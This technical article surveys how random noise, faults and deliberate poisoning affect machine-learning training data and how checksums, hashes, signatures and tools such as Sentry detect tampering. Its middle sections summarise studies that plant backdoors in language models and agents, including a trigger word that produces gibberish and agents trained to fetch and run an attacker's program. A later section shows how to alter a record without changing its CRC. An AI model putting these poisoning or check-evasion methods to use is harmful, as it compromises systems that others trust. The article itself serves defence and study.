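The table compares the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee, with unlimited data and computing time, when 1% of the examples are bad.

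| Model | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Malicious errors | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 2% | 1% |
| Nasty noise | 2% | 1.5%, or 1% with trusted unlabelled examples |

An adversary who can change only labels is as harmful as one who can change anything, if the learner gives fixed answers. In the tow truck example, the adversary did not need to alter the pictures.

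Realistic limits on computing time lower the rate of malicious errors that a learner can tolerate. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li's general method for fast learners tolerates a malicious error rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner needs when there are no errors. For s = 10,000, this is about 0.1%, up to a constant factor.

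Edited data may also be far harder than added data for efficient learners to handle. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that if the learner has to work for any distribution of examples, a class that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with nasty noise at the same rate, though with a larger error. But if the distribution is fixed in advance, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that for any multiple, such as a thousand, there are classes for which an efficient learner can tolerate that many times as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

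Contradictions in the data help to explain the difference. If the same picture appears once as "emergency" and once as "ordinary", at least one label must be false, which gives the learner a clue about what the adversary is doing. An adversary who can only add records may leave such pairs behind, but one who edits the genuine record leaves no contradiction.

### The mean of 1,000 numbers

An average shows the same differences without any learning theory. Suppose we have 1,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a mean of 50, and we replace ten of them with numbers in the same range.

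| Which ten numbers change | New value | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | Random, between 0 and 100 | typically about 0.13 up or down |
| Ten at random | 100 | about 0.5 up |
| The ten lowest | 100 | about 1 up |

In the first case, the changes mostly cancel out. In the second, the replaced numbers averaged about 50 and each becomes 100, so the total rises by about 500. In the third, the replaced numbers were close to 0, so the total rises by almost 1,000. The second case resembles malicious errors, and the third resembles nasty noise. The third does about twice as much damage as the second, as in the theorems.

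When 10,000 of a million numbers change, the typical effect of random replacement falls to 0.004, while the other two effects remain 0.5 and 1. Even if nobody changes anything, the mean of a random sample is typically off by about 0.9 for 1,000 numbers and 0.03 for a million. The effect of the worst attack is therefore only slightly larger than ordinary sampling error in the small sample, but about 35 times larger in the large one.

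Faults can also push the mean in one direction. If ten numbers at random become 0, perhaps because a faulty program writes zeros for values it cannot read, the mean falls by about 0.5. More data won't correct this. Leaking memory cells can have a similar but weaker effect on brightness values, because cells that store 1 as a full charge can only change from 1 to 0. A fault that makes the same kind of error every time can therefore do as much harm as the second case in the table, even though nobody intended it.

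Without the limit of 100, a single value of 1.7 × 10³⁸, the result of the exponent flip in the scaled pixel, would raise the mean of 1,000 numbers to about 10³⁵ but barely move the median. Against the third attack, however, the median is no better than the mean. Moving the ten lowest numbers to the top shifts the middle of the list by ten places, which raises the median from about 50 to about 51.

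### Which model fits which cause

Someone with write access who reads the shards and edits chosen records resembles the adversary in the nasty noise model. Someone with the Microsoft link could have done this. An attacker who can only add records, for example by publishing false web pages for a crawler to collect, is closer to the malicious noise adversary. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) makes the same distinction between an adversary who inspects all the clean samples before deciding which to replace and one who can only inject bad samples. If the attacker writes all the false pages in advance without seeing the rest of the data, Huber's model is enough to describe the attack.

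Other attacks fall in between. Someone who buys expired domains can replace the images hosted there but can't change their captions. Chance determines which domains have expired, but the buyer can choose those with the most useful captions from the ones for sale, which is more choice than the malicious model allows. A Rowhammer attacker has less choice, because the chip determines which bits can flip and in which direction.

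The random label noise model describes few hardware faults well, because in that model labels flip independently and equally often for every kind of record. A defective processor core, for example, tends to fail on the same inputs each time. If a project spreads similar records over 1,000 machines, one bad core will affect few of them, and correct labels will far outnumber false ones. But if one machine handles all the night pictures, a bad core in that machine could mislabel most of them, as in the stop sign example.

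Random label noise, malicious errors and Huber's model all assume that records go bad independently, but disk errors come in clusters. Nasty noise allows any arrangement of bad records, but their number has to stay near its average. Disk faults may leave most copies of a dataset perfect while one copy loses thousands of records, so the average rate describes neither kind of copy. Kearns and Li mention a stronger version of their malicious error model, in which the adversary may change any fixed fraction of the sample, as a realistic description of "error bursts". This version covers disk faults if there is a known limit on the damage to the copy in use.

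Shuffling the records before writing them to shards would make disk faults more like the random errors in the theory, because a damaged stretch of disk would destroy a random selection of records instead of a whole class. The number of lost records would be as unpredictable as it was without shuffling.

### Where the bounds mislead for neural networks

For real networks, the worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic. In the proofs, the two rules differ on a single example that recurs often in the data. Blanc showed that without heavily repeated examples, a learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one with random answers. Photographs in a large dataset are mostly different, so the lower limits are probably more relevant for them, but web text contains many exact duplicates.

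The learner in these models also has no information except the corrupted data. A real project could ask the customer which category a few tow trucks belong in, and even that small set of trusted labels would settle the choice between rules A and B. The adversary's knowledge is equally unrealistic, since few intruders would know exactly how the training program works and what every record contains.

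The guarantees for random label noise are also hard to apply to neural networks. They assume that the learner finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels, in a class of rules that is small compared with the amount of data. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best fit, and a large network can often memorise its training set, including the false labels. We therefore can't use the formula for random noise to predict how many extra pictures a network will need.

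The bounds can also be too optimistic, because ε is an average over ordinary examples. Kearns and Li note that a learner may in effect ignore very rare examples, since they add almost nothing to the error. If a disk fault destroys one class out of 1,000 equally common ones, the error may rise by only 0.1 percentage points, but the model may fail on every picture of that class. A backdoor need not raise the error, because its trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary inputs. A model can therefore meet any target for ε and still give the output the attacker chose whenever the trigger is present.

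## Experiments with random noise and with planted examples

Neural networks can tolerate more random error than worst-case theory suggests. Rolnick and colleagues make this claim about label noise in the title of their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. But work on noisy labels has mostly used small models and datasets, as Zhang, Garg and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026). Language models also have no separate labels, because they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A wrong token is first a false label, then a false input for every later prediction in the passage.

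### Random tokens in GPT-2's training text

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The clean text was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 8 billion tokens. For the noise, they drew tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, making roughly 100 of them more frequent because gibberish on broken web pages also repeats some tokens. They trained one model on each of three mixtures, in which noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training set.

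The noise had little effect on how well the models predicted clean text. With 5% noise the loss was 0.2% higher than for a model trained on clean text, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. Part of the increase arose because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the noisy ones trained on less real text. With a simple classifier on top, the clean model's average accuracy on four text classification tests was 71.2%, and the noisy models scored between 71.1% and 71.3%.

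The position of the noise probably helped. Ru and colleagues appended it to the training set in one block, so nearly every training passage was either all real text or all noise. Gibberish rarely resembles the start of a real sentence, so a model can learn that anything may follow gibberish without changing its predictions for real text. The models also learned very little from the noise, and their loss on it fell only slowly.

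In a second kind of noise, most of the random tokens came from a band of about 2,000 neighbouring token numbers. At 5%, this noise raised the loss on clean text by less than the first kind did, but average accuracy with the simple classifier fell to 69.8%. Ru and colleagues conclude that the loss alone doesn't predict how useful a model will be. But the drop disappeared when they used a small neural network as the classifier (71.1%, against 71.0% for the clean model), so the useful information was apparently still in the model.

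These losses were all measured on clean text. An engineer who watched the loss on the training text itself would have noticed the noise easily. The best possible loss on a token drawn evenly from 50,256 is ln 50,256, or about 10.8, while a model like this reaches about 3 on real text. With 20% noise, the average would be roughly

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10.8 ≈ 4.6,

about half as high again as for clean text.

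### Noise that makes training diverge

Zhang and colleagues object that Ru and colleagues tested only a narrow kind of noise. They added random tokens to part of the data used for Meta's language model Llama 4 and looked for divergence, where the loss rises and does not come back down. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Since chance affects whether a run diverges, they repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. Without noise, no run diverged at any model size.

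The researchers put noise inside the documents in one of two ways. Insertion adds random tokens between the real ones, and overwriting replaces real tokens with random ones. At a noise level of 55%, insertion adds 1,100 random tokens to a 900-token document, while overwriting replaces about 495 of its tokens. They also varied how many different tokens the noise contained, because much real noise is repetitive. For example, a long hash code in a web page contains only digits and a few letters.

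In tests on a model with 540 million parameters at 55% noise, three results stood out:

- Noise made from fewer different tokens caused more divergence. The researchers tried vocabularies from 5 tokens up to all 200,000.
- The choice of the five tokens hardly mattered. Tokens that never occurred in the clean text did about as much harm as tokens that occurred 12 million times.
- Inserting caused more divergence than overwriting.

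The researchers then used the most harmful combination, five different tokens inserted at random places, to test how the amount of noise and the size of the model affected divergence. The 540-million-parameter model never diverged at 30% noise and always did at 70%. Larger models diverged more often, and the number of layers mattered much more than their width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs at only 5% noise. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, so a full-length training run would have had far more time to diverge.

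Zhang and colleagues also found a way to tell whether noisy data or a high learning rate, another common cause, made a run diverge. Both increase the scores that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In runs that diverged because of the learning rate, the largest score was above about 4,000. With noisy data, runs diverged at scores from about 1,800, and the score never exceeded 4,000. Normalising the values used to compute these scores, a technique called QK-layernorm, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise worsened predictions on clean text even in stable runs.

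A third study suggests that gibberish does less harm when it is separate from real text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the training sequences entirely with random tokens. Their 160-million-parameter models reached similar final losses across seeds, so presumably none diverged. But these models were smaller than any that Zhang and colleagues used, and their noise came from the full vocabulary, so the position of the noise may not be the main reason for the difference.

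Storage faults produce far less noise than any of these experiments used. The higher of the two error rates from CERN's tests was about 3 wrong bytes in 10 million. The mildest of Ru and colleagues' mixtures contained 1% noise, which is more than 30,000 times that rate. Disk and memory faults also usually overwrite data rather than insert it, and overwriting was the less harmful method. However, a fault that fills part of a shard with zeros would repeat a single token, and the most repetitive noise was the most harmful.

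### 250 planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also put random tokens into training text, but always after the same trigger. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish.

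The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random places in its training data, and the researchers ran every combination with three random seeds.

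Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack.

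The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. If the backdoor had required a fixed share of the data, an attacker would have needed more than 20 times as many documents for the larger model.

One likely reason is that the clean text contains no examples of the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model learns from the planted documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

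The contrast with GPT-2 shows how much the trigger matters. Even the mixture with 1% noise contained about 80 million random tokens, almost 200 times as many as the 250 planted documents contained. The model could learn to associate the planted gibberish with a trigger because it always followed the same word, while the scattered noise followed no consistent input.

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. A trigger of three Latin-sounding words made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs several updates to learn the association. One poisoned Pythia model scored within a percentage point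 of the original on seven standard tests.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. But raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training, and other attacks may need more or fewer.

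### Limits and tests from 2026

Companies normally train a language model further before releasing it, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic training of this kind. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on about 2,000 German questions with English answers almost removed it from Pythia. That was an easy test for the defender, because the examples contradicted the backdoor, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to contradict.

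The researchers also warn that more complex behaviours might need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar objection. Writing gibberish is much simpler than, say, secretly sending out a user's data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of which came from the attacker's documents. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

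One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such a path could occur on a user's own computer without any action by the attacker. The other was a string of ten rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the results at 0.1% with the more effective kind of planted document, which stated the rule in ordinary prose instead of imitating a conversation.

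| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so the success rate of a single attempt was lower. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. A test for the backdoor right after the first stage of training would probably have missed it, because it became active only once the model had learned the format of instructions.

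The results support the warning that poisoning can survive clean training and may get easier as models grow. They are less direct evidence for the figure of 250 documents. At 0.1% of the training data, the planted text came to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, and the largest model still ran the command in some cases at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, but it isn't a direct replication, because the behaviour, the models and the later training were different.

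Fine-tuning experiments from the same year again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a hidden data transfer, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the dataset. Training loss did not indicate how well the backdoor worked. In one setting, four runs ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

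### 48 relabelled truck recordings

Changing labels alone can also make a network misclassify nearly all of one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a single-author preprint, Dahme (2025) trained a network to recognise vehicles by their sound, using a small dataset of about 9,600 recordings in six classes from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as "car" without altering the sound. Averaged over three runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

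The 48 recordings that the attack relabelled were 0.5% of the dataset, but they were roughly a quarter of the trucks in the training set, which had only about 182. If a fault had changed 48 labels at random across the whole dataset, it would have relabelled only one or two trucks.

Overall accuracy is a poor test here because 84.4% of the recordings are cars. A program that always answered "car" would score only about three points less than the trained network. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. A separate score for each class would have revealed the problem.

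However, some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by around two points, but the reported accuracy didn't change. Either the clean network was already bad at trucks or the poisoned one had improved on other vehicles. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. The general point about rare classes doesn't depend on these numbers, but the exact success rate needs to be confirmed on a larger dataset.

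Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small white square to the sound images of the 48 trucks (the network receives each sound as a picture of its frequencies over time). The network misclassified 94.9% of trucks whether or not the square was present, so the attack had damaged its recognition of trucks in general instead of creating a backdoor. A backdoor needs enough clean examples of the class for the model to behave normally without the trigger. Similarly, the agents tested by Pallakonda and colleagues often made the hidden transfer without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

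### Random and chosen changes compared

The table shows one result from each of four studies. The random token counts are calculated from the noise level and the amount of training text.

| Experiment | What changed | Share of the data | Effect on the loss | Effect on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues, GPT-2 with 20% noise | About 2 billion random tokens | 20% | About 1% higher on clean text | Average accuracy about the same |
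| Zhang and colleagues, 35-layer model | About 260 million random tokens | 5% | Diverged in 3 of 20 runs | Not reported |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Not reported | Normal text without the trigger |
| Dahme, vehicle sounds | 48 labels | 0.5% | Not reported | Same overall accuracy, but most trucks misclassified |

Souly and colleagues did not compare the training loss of poisoned and clean models, but a rough estimate shows that the difference would be tiny. Suppose each token in the planted documents adds 10 to the loss. For the largest model, the average over the whole run would rise by

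10 × 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00002.

An engineer could not distinguish the effect of a few hundred planted documents on the training loss from ordinary variation between batches. Random noise in the quantities that Ru and colleagues used would be obvious in the loss, although it barely affected the finished model. The loss is therefore a reasonable way to detect a badly damaged dataset, but it is close to useless for detecting so few planted documents.

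The comparison has serious gaps. The studies measure different harms, and there is no common scale for a slightly higher loss, a failed training run, gibberish after a trigger and a network that can't recognise trucks. They also differ in model, data and length of training. The fairest test would make the same number of changes to the same dataset, once at random and once deliberately, but none of the studies did this.

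None of these studies reproduced the errors of real disks or memory. Overwriting single tokens comes closest to bit flips, but a flip can turn a token into only a few others, and Zhang and colleagues reported their test of overwriting at a noise level of 55%. No study put 64 KB of an older file into the middle of a newer one. Such a passage might be readable, so results for gibberish are a poor guide to what a model would learn from it.

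Faults that follow a pattern could be more harmful than the noise experiments suggest. If a defective processor core garbled the text after one string in a few hundred documents, those documents would look much like the ones Souly and colleagues planted. A model might then learn to write gibberish after that string, even though nobody intended it. No such case appears to be on record, and most faults would probably affect too few documents or vary too much for a model to learn anything from them.

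## What checksums, hashes and signatures catch

Checksums, hashes and signatures compare data with a record of what it should contain. They can reveal even one planted document if someone added it after the project made the record, whereas the training loss is close to useless for finding a few hundred. An attacker who can edit the record can often defeat the check.

### Why a CRC catches faults but not attackers

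As with network packets, a thoroughly garbled record has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching its original 32-bit CRC. If each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training pictures had its own CRC and a fault garbled them all, the chance that at least one would pass the check would be about 1 in 3,400.

An attacker can reliably alter a record without changing its CRC, because a CRC is linear. Each bit of the record has a fixed pattern, and the CRC is the XOR of the patterns for all the bits that are 1. Flipping a bit always flips the same bits of the CRC, whatever the rest of the record contains. The attacker can then flip other bits in the record to cancel the change.

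A 3-bit CRC shows how. Suppose a record consists of a four-bit class label and a four-bit brightness value. With one standard choice of CRC, the bits have these patterns:

| Bit worth | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the label | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
| Pattern in the brightness | 101 | 111 | 110 | 011 |

If the label is 3 (0011) and the brightness is 8 (1000), the CRC combines 010, 001 and 101, which gives 110. Changing the label to 7 flips the bit worth 4, whose pattern is 100, so the CRC becomes 010. The attacker then flips the brightness bits worth 4 and 1. Their patterns, 111 and 011, combine to 100, which cancels the first change. The record now has label 7, brightness 13 and the original CRC of 110.

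Practical CRCs also mix in constants, but these don't depend on the data, so the same flips still cancel. For a 32-bit CRC, 32 neighbouring bits are always enough to balance any change elsewhere in the record. An attacker therefore needs only four neighbouring bytes that can be changed unnoticed, for example in a picture's comment field. If the attacker can also edit the stored CRC, computing a new one is even easier.

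### Where to keep the expected hash

With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, no fixed pattern of changes to the data leaves the hash the same. Flipping one bit of the data changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, and nobody can predict which ones without computing the new hash. Matching a given hash by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. But an attacker who can edit the expected hash can replace it with the hash of the altered data, so the check reliably reveals tampering only if the expected hash is stored where the attacker can't change it.

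Streaming, a program from the AI company MosaicML, downloads dataset shards during training. According to MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval*, the dataset's index file sits in the same remote folder as the shards. Streaming takes the expected hashes from that index, according to MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.stream*. Anyone who can write to the folder can therefore replace a shard and put its new hash in the index, and the check will pass. The check still catches accidental corruption, because a fault is very unlikely to change both files consistently.

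PyTorch's *HashChecker* describes a more flexible method, in which the user supplies the expected hashes. A project can keep these hashes with its code, where people who can edit the data have no write access.

The older hashes MD5 and SHA-1 have another weakness, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. It is still infeasible to make a new file with the same hash as somebody else's existing file, so both remain good at catching faults. But a dishonest supplier could prepare two versions of a shard with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review and swap in the other later. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind. MosaicML's guide uses SHA-1 in its example.

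### What a signature adds

A trusted hash works for only one version of a file. If the publisher corrects a label, every user needs a new hash and a safe way to get it. With digital signatures, a user has to get the publisher's public key safely only once. The publisher can then sign the manifest of each new version and store the signature next to the data. An intruder can rewrite the shards and the manifest, but cannot sign the new manifest without the secret key.

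The user still has to know whose key to trust. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how Sigstore, a system for signing software, handles this by tying each signature to the signer's identity and recording it in a log. The signed file lists each dataset or model with its hash and comes with the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. A company that monitors the log can notice a signature in its name that it didn't make.

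Signatures do not help if someone steals the secret key. They also do not help if a program automatically signs whatever is in a folder, because an intruder can alter the data just before the program runs.

A valid signature doesn't show that the data is the current version. Suppose a project corrects some labels and signs the new version, and an attacker then puts back the old shards with their old manifest and signature. The signature is genuine, so the check passes. A user could detect the substitution by comparing the data with the current version's hash or, if they know which version to expect, by checking a version number in the signed manifest.

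### Checking one shard with a Merkle tree

If a dataset has only a single hash, anyone who wants to check one shard has to read all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each shard separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root, which the publisher signs.

The table shows a tree for four shards, with made-up hashes of two characters. A SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64.

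| Value | What it is a hash of | Original | After a change to shard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shard A | 4f | 4f |
| B | Shard B | 91 | 91 |
| C | Shard C | d8 | 15 |
| D | Shard D | 2a | 2a |
| AB | Values A and B | 63 | 63 |
| CD | Values C and D | b7 | 9c |
| Root | Values AB and CD | 0e | f2 |

A machine that needs only shard C downloads that shard and two hashes, 2a for D and 63 for AB. It hashes the shard to get d8, combines d8 with 2a to get b7, and combines 63 with b7 to get 0e. This matches the signed root, so the shard is correct, and the machine has not read A, B or D. If someone had altered shard C, the result would have been f2. An attacker could also send false values in place of 2a and 63, but cannot feasibly find any that lead to 0e.

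For a dataset with few shards, the tree has little advantage over a signed manifest. A manifest for the roughly 2,800 shards of Apertus is about 90 kilobytes, so any machine can download it before checking the shards. The tree is more useful for individual records. A list of hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would be 160 gigabytes, while a tree lets a user check one image with 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte. When one image changes, the publisher recomputes only the hashes on the path from that image to the root.

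OpenFL's *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* describes a loader that uses a root hash to check items as it loads them. OpenFL is software for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

### What common formats and loaders check by default

TFRecord, a file format for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, stores each record as its length, a CRC of the length, the data and a CRC of the data, according to TensorFlow's *TFRecord and tf.train.Example*. The length needs its own check because a wrong length would make a program reading the file look for the next record in the wrong place.

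The format scrambles each CRC before storing it. Hackage's *TensorFlow CRC32C* explains that this makes it safe to store a CRC inside data that has a CRC of its own. The scrambling doesn't protect against tampering, because the formula is public and an attacker can apply it after changing a record. Deleting or duplicating a whole record is even easier, because each CRC covers only its own record and the others stay valid.

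A bad CRC is noticed only if the program reading the file checks it. The TFRecord reader in Apache Beam, a system for processing large datasets, recomputes the data's CRC and rejects the record if it doesn't match. A reader for the Go programming language always checks the length but checks the data only on request, according to pkg.go.dev. TensorFlow has an error, *tf.errors.DataLossError*, for unrecoverable corruption or truncation of files.

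Hugging Face's *Builder classes* lists three verification settings for Hugging Face Datasets, a widely used library for downloading and preparing datasets. The strictest verifies the number of downloaded files and their checksums, as well as the dataset's splits, such as its training and test parts. The default skips the checks on downloaded files to avoid delays the first time someone prepares a dataset, and the third setting checks nothing. By default, the library also reuses a prepared copy if it finds one on the machine.

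MosaicML's Streaming does not check hashes by default either. The dataset's creator has to store hashes in the index, and anyone training on it has to turn on the check, which may slow loading, according to the guide.

Even with the check on, the program verifies a shard only when downloading it, so a copy already on the local disk goes straight to training. If the shard is compressed, the program hashes the compressed file but not the decompressed copy it saves, so a processor error during decompression would go unnoticed. If the shard is uncompressed, the program reads the file back right after downloading it, so it may hash a correct copy in the page cache while the disk holds a wrong one.

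These defaults make sense for someone trying out a small dataset on a laptop, who can download it again if something looks wrong. They are harder to justify for a training run that takes weeks.

### The gap between checking and use

A check at download shows only that the data was correct at that moment. Suppose a project downloads a shard on Monday and its hash matches. On Wednesday a disk fault damages a block, or a contractor edits a label. On Friday the training run reads the changed shard, but the log still shows a successful check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

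Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe the same problem for models. The main processor usually computes the hash before the program copies the model to the accelerator, and the model can change in between. They propose computing the hash on the accelerator, so that the model does not have to move between the check and its use. The gap is longer for dataset records, because the loader still has to decode, shuffle and batch them after the check.

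Checking data at every read shortens the time between the check and the data's use. NVIDIA offers a storage system that can compare an object with its stored checksum whenever a program reads it, and does not deliver the object if they differ. The default checksum, xxhash, is fast but not cryptographic, so the check mainly protects against faults rather than tampering.

Frequent checks take time. Spoczynski and Melara report that a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash the language model GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB in their tests, a speed of about 330 MB per second. At that speed, one process would need more than two days to hash the 63 TB of training text for Apertus, but 100 processes sharing the work could finish in about half an hour. Checking every shard once before a large training run therefore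 seems practical. Checking every record just before the model uses it is harder, and Sentry is an attempt to do that.

### Sentry

Sentry checks signed models and datasets in GPU memory. Its threat model allows an attacker to tamper with data in transit, on the user's disk or on a compromised hosting site, at any time before the data reaches the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the publisher and the user run the signing and checking software on secure machines, and that the system for distributing public keys is secure.

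The publisher hashes each record, adds up the hashes and signs the total. During training, Sentry loads each batch into GPU memory, hashes its records and adds the hashes to a running total. After the last batch, it compares this total with the signed one. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the records, so the method works even though training shuffles them.

Suppose three records have the hashes 37, 85 and 60, and Sentry keeps only the last two digits of the sum. The total is 82 whatever order the records are in. If someone alters the second record and its hash becomes 12, the total changes to 09. Sentry's actual hashes each consist of 32 numbers of 16 bits, and it adds up the numbers in each position separately, a method called a lattice hash. If a dataset combines records from several publishers, Sentry keeps a separate total for each publisher.

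The method has several weaknesses:

- Sentry compares the totals only after it has processed the whole dataset, by which time the model has already learned from any altered records. The project then has to go back to an earlier saved model. If a language model reads its text only once, the alarm comes at the end of training.
- Because order makes no difference to the total, Sentry cannot detect the reordering and reshuffling attacks of Shumailov and colleagues. It can detect a loader that repeats some records and leaves others out.
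- Gan and Ghodsi describe hashing a picture's pixels but do not mention including its label. If Sentry leaves out the label, an attacker could relabel every ambulance as a taxi without changing the total.
- A sum of hashes has to be longer than an ordinary hash to be as secure, because an attacker who can alter many records can search for a combination that gives the right total. At 64 bytes, Sentry's total may be too short to stop someone who can rewrite tens of thousands of records.

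Sentry also doesn't detect changes made after it hashes the data. Random cropping and rotation come later, so tampered code at that stage can still alter the pictures. Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an NVIDIA A6000, the card on which GPUHammer and GPUThor flipped bits in memory. An attacker who can flip bits during training could change a record after Sentry has hashed it.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry's speed with that of a system that did the same work on the CPU, using 50,000 tiny pictures from CIFAR-10 and about 40,000 short texts from HellaSwag. Sentry processed the pictures up to 27 times as fast and the texts up to 10 times as fast. Part of the gain came from moving the decoding and cropping to the GPU, which a project could do without checking anything.

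The table shows how much of the total processing time went on checking.

| System and batch size | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor, 32 records per batch | 41% | 76% |
| Sentry, 32 records per batch | 13% | 5% |
| Sentry, 512 records per batch | 15% | 7% |

The paper describes the last row as a decrease, although both figures are higher than in the row above. Going from one publisher to 128 made checking 15% slower, and verifying all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds. The stored hashes and publisher labels made the picture dataset 6.5% larger and the text dataset 5% larger. The percentage would be much smaller for larger pictures.

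Gan and Ghodsi do not report how many bytes of training data Sentry can check per second. For models, the largest speed-ups over the CPU were 269 times with ordinary hashes in a Merkle tree and 500 times with lattice hashes, both for GPT2-XL. If the 269-fold speed-up applies to the test that took 26 seconds, the GPU hashed about 90 GB per second. This is only a rough guide for datasets, because reading from storage took up to 84% of the processing time. CIFAR-10 is only about 150 MB, so the tests also don't show how Sentry would perform on many terabytes spread over thousands of GPUs.

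Spoczynski and Melara argue that existing methods of signing models on GPUs don't prove that the check ran correctly. An attacker who controls the machine could replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. Their solution requires a secure connection between a protected virtual machine and the GPU, which they describe as a future hardware feature.

### The 2025 guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint, non-binding guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

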